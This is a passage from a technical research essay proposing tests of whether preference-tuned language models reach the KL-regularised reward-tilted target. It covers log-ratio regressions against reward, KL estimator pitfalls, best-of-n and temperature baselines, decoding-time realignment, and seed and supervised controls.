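| 4 | 2 | +2.0 | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| Fitted slope | | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| R² | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The weakly tilted model also reweighted responses by reward, but as if β were 2, which could happen if training stopped early. The scattered model has the right slope, but the odds between responses 2 and 3 changed by a factor of $e^3$, about 20, which reward cannot explain because both responses earned the same reward.

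Researchers can test the two views without knowing β by comparing responses with equal rewards. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) derives an ideal update that gives such responses the same multiplier. In RLVR, the correct answers to one problem should therefore all have the same log ratio. Researchers could check this on Olmo 3's RLVR stage, but that stage has no KL penalty, so many other policies would score equally well on its objective.

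The local view is true only if the fit is good and the target is close to the reference policy, and a good fit does not guarantee that the target is close. If rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the target is $s^2/(2\beta^2)$ nats from the reference policy. At β = 0.1, that is 2 nats when $s$ is 0.2 and 50 nats when $s$ is 1.

The plot needs a reward from human judges or a separately trained model, because DPO's implicit reward would give every model a perfect line. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that any policy has such a reward, equal to $\beta \log \rho$ up to a constant for each prompt. Even the scattered model would pass, because responses 2 and 3 would receive implicit rewards of +0.75 and −0.75.

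Several things could spoil the result:

- **Errors in the reward** flatten the line. If 30 per cent of the variance in the measured rewards is error, an exact tilt at β = 0.1 shows a slope of about 7 instead of 10, with scatter around it. For an RLHF run, the researcher can avoid this by using the reward model that trained the policy. For DPO, fitting two reward models to separate halves of the preference data gives an idea of how large the errors are.
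- **Length** affects both axes. A long response has more tokens over which small changes can add up, and many reward models favour long responses. The regression should include length as a second variable. Some DPO recipes divide log ratios by length in the loss, and for those the line should appear in the log ratio per token.
- **A refreshed reference** steepens the line. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows that, with pass-or-fail rewards, each exact round multiplies the odds of a correct response by $e^{1/\beta}$. After three rounds the slope against the original model would be $3/\beta$.
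- **The code for the penalty** may not implement the stated objective.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines how training programs estimate and apply the KL penalty. A program estimates the KL from samples, then either subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss. The paper studies four common combinations of estimator and placement, and only one gives a gradient that is correct on average. Another has an average gradient of zero, so on average it applies no penalty.

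GRPO's usual version adds a KL estimate called K3 to the loss. For one-token responses, K3's average gradient equals that of the forward KL, not the reverse KL. The optimum is then the forward-KL optimum given earlier, where the log ratio rises with reward along a curve. A researcher who expected a straight line could wrongly conclude that a well-trained model had not reached its optimum.

### Pairwise versions of the regression

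The closest existing study, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), uses pairs of responses for which the share of raters preferring each is known. From those shares and the reference probabilities, it calculates how often a perfectly optimised model would give the preferred response the higher probability, then measures how often real models do. Zephyr-7B-DPO did so for 42 per cent of pairs, against a median of 99 per cent for the ideal model over a range of β. After an adjustment for length, the figures were 54 and 98 per cent. Across four tuned models, the gap ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points.

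These models were not at the optimum for those preferences. They seem to have moved too little from the reference policy, since Chen and colleagues also found that DPO rarely corrected a ranking that the reference policy had wrong. That fits the local view's claim about the size of the change but is evidence against its formula. However, the models had learned from other preference data, so their own targets may have ranked some pairs differently. The ideal score may also be inflated, because the formula gives infinite odds whenever all the raters agree, and a small panel can agree by chance.

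Other studies have compared log ratios with rewards for different purposes. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.5 to 0.75 between a log-ratio reward and the true outcome within groups of responses to one prompt. This means that 75 to 88 per cent of pairs are in the right order. But the log ratio came from a model trained to predict outcomes, not from a tuned policy. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025), models whose implicit rewards agreed better with a benchmark also performed better, but this comparison between models does not show how well any one of them fits a line. Nobody appears to have published the full regression for a preference-tuned model.

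### Estimating the KL

The next test compares policies at equal KL, so an error in estimating the KL would invalidate the comparison. The simple sampling estimate described earlier, known as K1, averages $\log \rho$. Another estimate, K3, averages $\log \rho + 1/\rho - 1$. The added term, $1/\rho - 1$, should average zero, and the full expression is never negative for any sample.

Amini and colleagues compared these estimates on a GPT-2 model that they had tuned with DPO to write positive film reviews. They used 512 prompts and 4,000 samples for each. The table shows the average estimate and its standard deviation when each estimate uses one sample per prompt:

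| Estimator | KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| K1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 |
| K3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 |
| Exact next-token KL at each sampled position | 6.76 ± 0.11 |

K3 did badly because of the responses that tuning had nearly eliminated. The original model often wrote negative reviews, so when the tuned model occasionally produced one, $1/\rho$ was very large.

K3's average was also 0.48 nats too low, which means that $1/\rho$ averaged about 0.52 instead of 1. Amini and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability. But the average would also fall to about half if half of the reference policy's probability lay on responses that the tuned model almost never wrote, because the samples would leave those responses out. The shortfall is therefore worth reporting, even though K3 is a poor way to measure the KL.

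The samples must also come from the distributions being compared. Otherwise, according to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the result estimates neither KL. Top-p sampling breaks this condition because it keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability such as 0.95. Removing 5 per cent of the probability at a position and rescaling the rest raises the remaining tokens' log-probabilities by about 0.05 nats, which can add up to 26 nats over 500 tokens.

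A study that measures KL divergence should sample at temperature 1 with no truncation. KL can be undefined between truncated distributions, which is partly why *Sparse but Critical* measured Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which are sensible settings for studying what users see but unsuitable for measuring KL.

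### Baselines at the same distance

A tuned model whose KL divergence from its reference policy is 1.84 nats is about as far from that policy as best-of-16 sampling. A researcher can generate best-of-16 responses with the same reward model and compare them with the tuned model's responses for reward, variety and content. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives reasons to expect the suitably scaled KL between best-of-n and the reward-tilted target to vanish in the limit, so best-of-n can stand in for the target. If the tuned model has less variety than best-of-n at the same distance, training has probably removed variety that the reward did not require it to lose.

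The other baseline is the reference policy at a lower temperature, a form of the sharpening described earlier. The earlier three-response example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, shows how much policies at nearly the same distance can differ:

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Reward tilt, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.064 | 0.297 |
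| Best-of-3 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 1.055 | 0.325 |
| Sharpened, α = 3.7 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.001 | 0.074 | 0.296 |

If a tuned model resembled the sharpened policy more closely than it resembled best-of-n sampling, its training would have made it more confident while making little use of the preferences.

Lowering the temperature token by token differs from sharpening the distribution over whole responses, as Mittal and colleagues stress. Suppose a model opens with "Yes" 60 per cent of the time and then gives one of ten equally likely explanations. The other 40 per cent of the time, it opens with "No" and always continues with the same sentence. Squaring the next-token probabilities raises "Yes" to 69 per cent. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses raises "No" to 82 per cent, because the "No" response is more likely than any single "Yes" response. The study should test both token-level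 and whole-response sharpening.

Distance is a practical obstacle. Matching a model that has moved 20 nats would take best-of-n with about 1.3 billion samples. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, offer a way to bring the tuned model closer. They prove that the targets for different values of β all have the form

$$\pi_\lambda(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\rho(y)^{\lambda}.$$

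The formula gives the reference policy at $\lambda = 0$ and the tuned model at $\lambda = 1$. Other values correspond to training with $\beta/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. The method approximates the formula by mixing the two models' token scores at each step. The researcher could lower $\lambda$ until the KL is small enough for best-of-n to match.

Liu and colleagues' experiments also test the reweighting account. They trained summarisation models at β = 0.1, then compared mixtures for β between 0.01 and 0.2 with models retrained at those values. The mixtures and the retrained models generally had similar win rates according to a judge model, even when $\lambda$ was above 1, which goes beyond the tuned model. In a simpler task that rewarded length, their summaries were also similar in length. But models with the same win rate can write different things, and in other experiments large values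 of $\lambda$ made the text incoherent.

A sharper test would compare the retrained models' probabilities. If both models are at their optima, a response's log ratio at β = 0.05 should be exactly twice its log ratio at β = 0.1, apart from a constant for each prompt. This test requires no reward model, so errors in the reward cannot affect it.

Sampling from the mixtures takes about twice as long as sampling from a single model. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains one model to imitate the mixture, which would make large samples faster to draw but add another source of error.

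Existing comparisons with these baselines, including Kirk and colleagues' test of best-of-16, did not compare the methods at equal KL. In *RewardBench 2*, a reward model's benchmark score predicted best-of-n results well but PPO results poorly. PPO did much worse when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or was trained on different prompts. Best-of-n and PPO evidently respond differently to the same reward, but we don't know how much they would differ at equal KL.

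The temperature comparisons come from studies of RLVR. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, which took a temperature of 0.9 on one competition set. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared Qwen3-4B with an RL-trained version. When sampled at a single temperature, the original solved slightly fewer problems than the trained model, however many samples it drew. When its samples covered temperatures from 0 to 1.4, it solved as many, and each model failed on three problems. Varying the temperature was therefore enough to produce part of what looked like new ability.

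### Scoring the reference policy's own samples

Samples from the tuned model rarely include the responses that tuning made much less likely. To find them, the researcher has to sample from the reference policy and compute each sample's probability under the tuned model. The average of $-\log \rho$ over these samples estimates the forward KL, and the distribution of the individual values shows whether a few responses lost probability or most did.

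The samples can also be used to check coverage, because the average of $\rho$ over the reference policy's full distribution is exactly 1. If the average over 1,000 samples is 0.02, about 98 per cent of the tuned model's probability is on responses the samples did not represent.

Coverage can be low even when the tuned model says nothing new. Small drifts across many tokens can add up to 10 nats, and at that distance the sample average will usually be close to zero even if only the wording has changed. Likelihood displacement can have the same effect. The researcher should therefore also group responses by meaning and check which groups common in the reference samples have disappeared from the tuned ones.

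Theory alone predicts only that bad responses become rarer, not how much rarer. In the undated draft *Characterizing Output Distribution Shift under Preference Tuning under the Bradley-Terry Model*, Huang treats the reference policy as a mixture of aligned and unaligned responses and argues that tuning shrinks the unaligned share without eliminating it. Huang assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, and that if reward is correlated with a response's probability in the aligned part, exponentiated reward is too. The second assumption can fail when β is small, because a few very high rewards then dominate. Both views accept that the unaligned share stays above zero, so the open question is how far it falls, for example to a half or to a billionth of its former size.

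It is tempting to skip the tuned model and predict the target by reweighting reference samples, giving each a weight of $w = \exp(r/\beta)/Z$. The limit on this is the effective sample size, the number of ordinary samples that would give equally precise results. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, give it as

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + \chi^2}, \qquad 1 + \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[w^2\big].$$

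With pass-or-fail rewards and β = 0.1, 1,000 samples have an effective sample size of about 100 if one response in ten passes, but only about one if one in a thousand does. By Jensen's inequality, $1 + \chi^2$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, so when the KL is 10 nats, a researcher needs at least 22,000 samples for an effective sample size of one. Plotting log ratios against reward avoids this problem because it scores each response directly.

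Wei and colleagues studied RLVR by scoring text written by the base model. Studies of DPO have mostly scored responses from the preference data or from another model. No one seems to have systematically counted what a DPO or PPO model has lost from its reference policy's own output, though doing so would need only released checkpoints.

### Prompts far from the training data

Researchers can repeat the same measurements on prompts that differ increasingly from the preference data: other tasks, other languages, and plain text for the model to continue. KL should fall towards zero on these prompts if the local view is right, whereas much of the change should remain if the global view is right. Dierking and colleagues' evidence on preference tuning covers answers but not KL.

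A prompt that looks new may overlap with the model's training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* checked 15 test sets for sequences of 13 words or symbols that also occurred in Olmo 3's post-training data. Nine had an overlap of 2 per cent or less, but the other six, including HumanEval and IFEval, had 7 to 30 per cent.

Low KL on a distant prompt can also be uninformative. If the reference policy nearly always answers "Paris", the other answers have so little probability that a reweighting would usually barely change the distribution. The near and distant prompts should have similar response lengths and entropy under the reference policy.

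Chat templates, the markers that separate the user's message from the reply, can also distort the KL. If one model ends its replies with a marker that the other has hardly seen, that single token can add more to the KL than the rest of the response. An SFT model and its DPO successor normally share a template, but a base model and a chat model often do not. Running the distant prompts with and without the template would show whether the change depends on addressing the model as an assistant.

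### New seeds and a supervised control

The reward-tilted target is a single distribution, so training runs that reach it should agree regardless of random seed. A researcher could repeat one DPO stage with five seeds and measure the KL divergence between the runs and from each run to the reference policy. If each run is 10 nats from the reference policy and 1 nat from the others, the preferences determined most of the change. If the runs are instead 8 nats from one another, chance in the data order or the sampling determined much of it. Differences in numerical rounding can produce a small apparent KL, so the researcher should first score one model twice with the study's software.

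Amini and colleagues ran a similar test, repeating RLHF five times with each of two estimators of the KL gradient. Reward and KL varied widely between runs with the noisier K1-style estimator, while all five runs with the exact next-token version reached high rewards at a reasonable KL. Some variation between seeds may therefore come from noise in the penalty, which better code would reduce. Amini and colleagues did not compare responses across runs.

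The supervised control starts from the same SFT checkpoint as the DPO model and trains only on the preferred responses from the same pairs, stopping when its KL matches the DPO model's. Both models therefore train on the same good examples, but only the DPO model learns from comparisons. The local view predicts that the DPO model changes fewer token positions than the control and keeps more of the reference policy's responses. If the two models lose the same responses, the cause is probably the text of the examples rather than the preferences. *Sparse but Critical* compared RLVR with supervised tuning but did not match the two models' KL. The matched comparison and the repeated seeds still need to be run for DPO.
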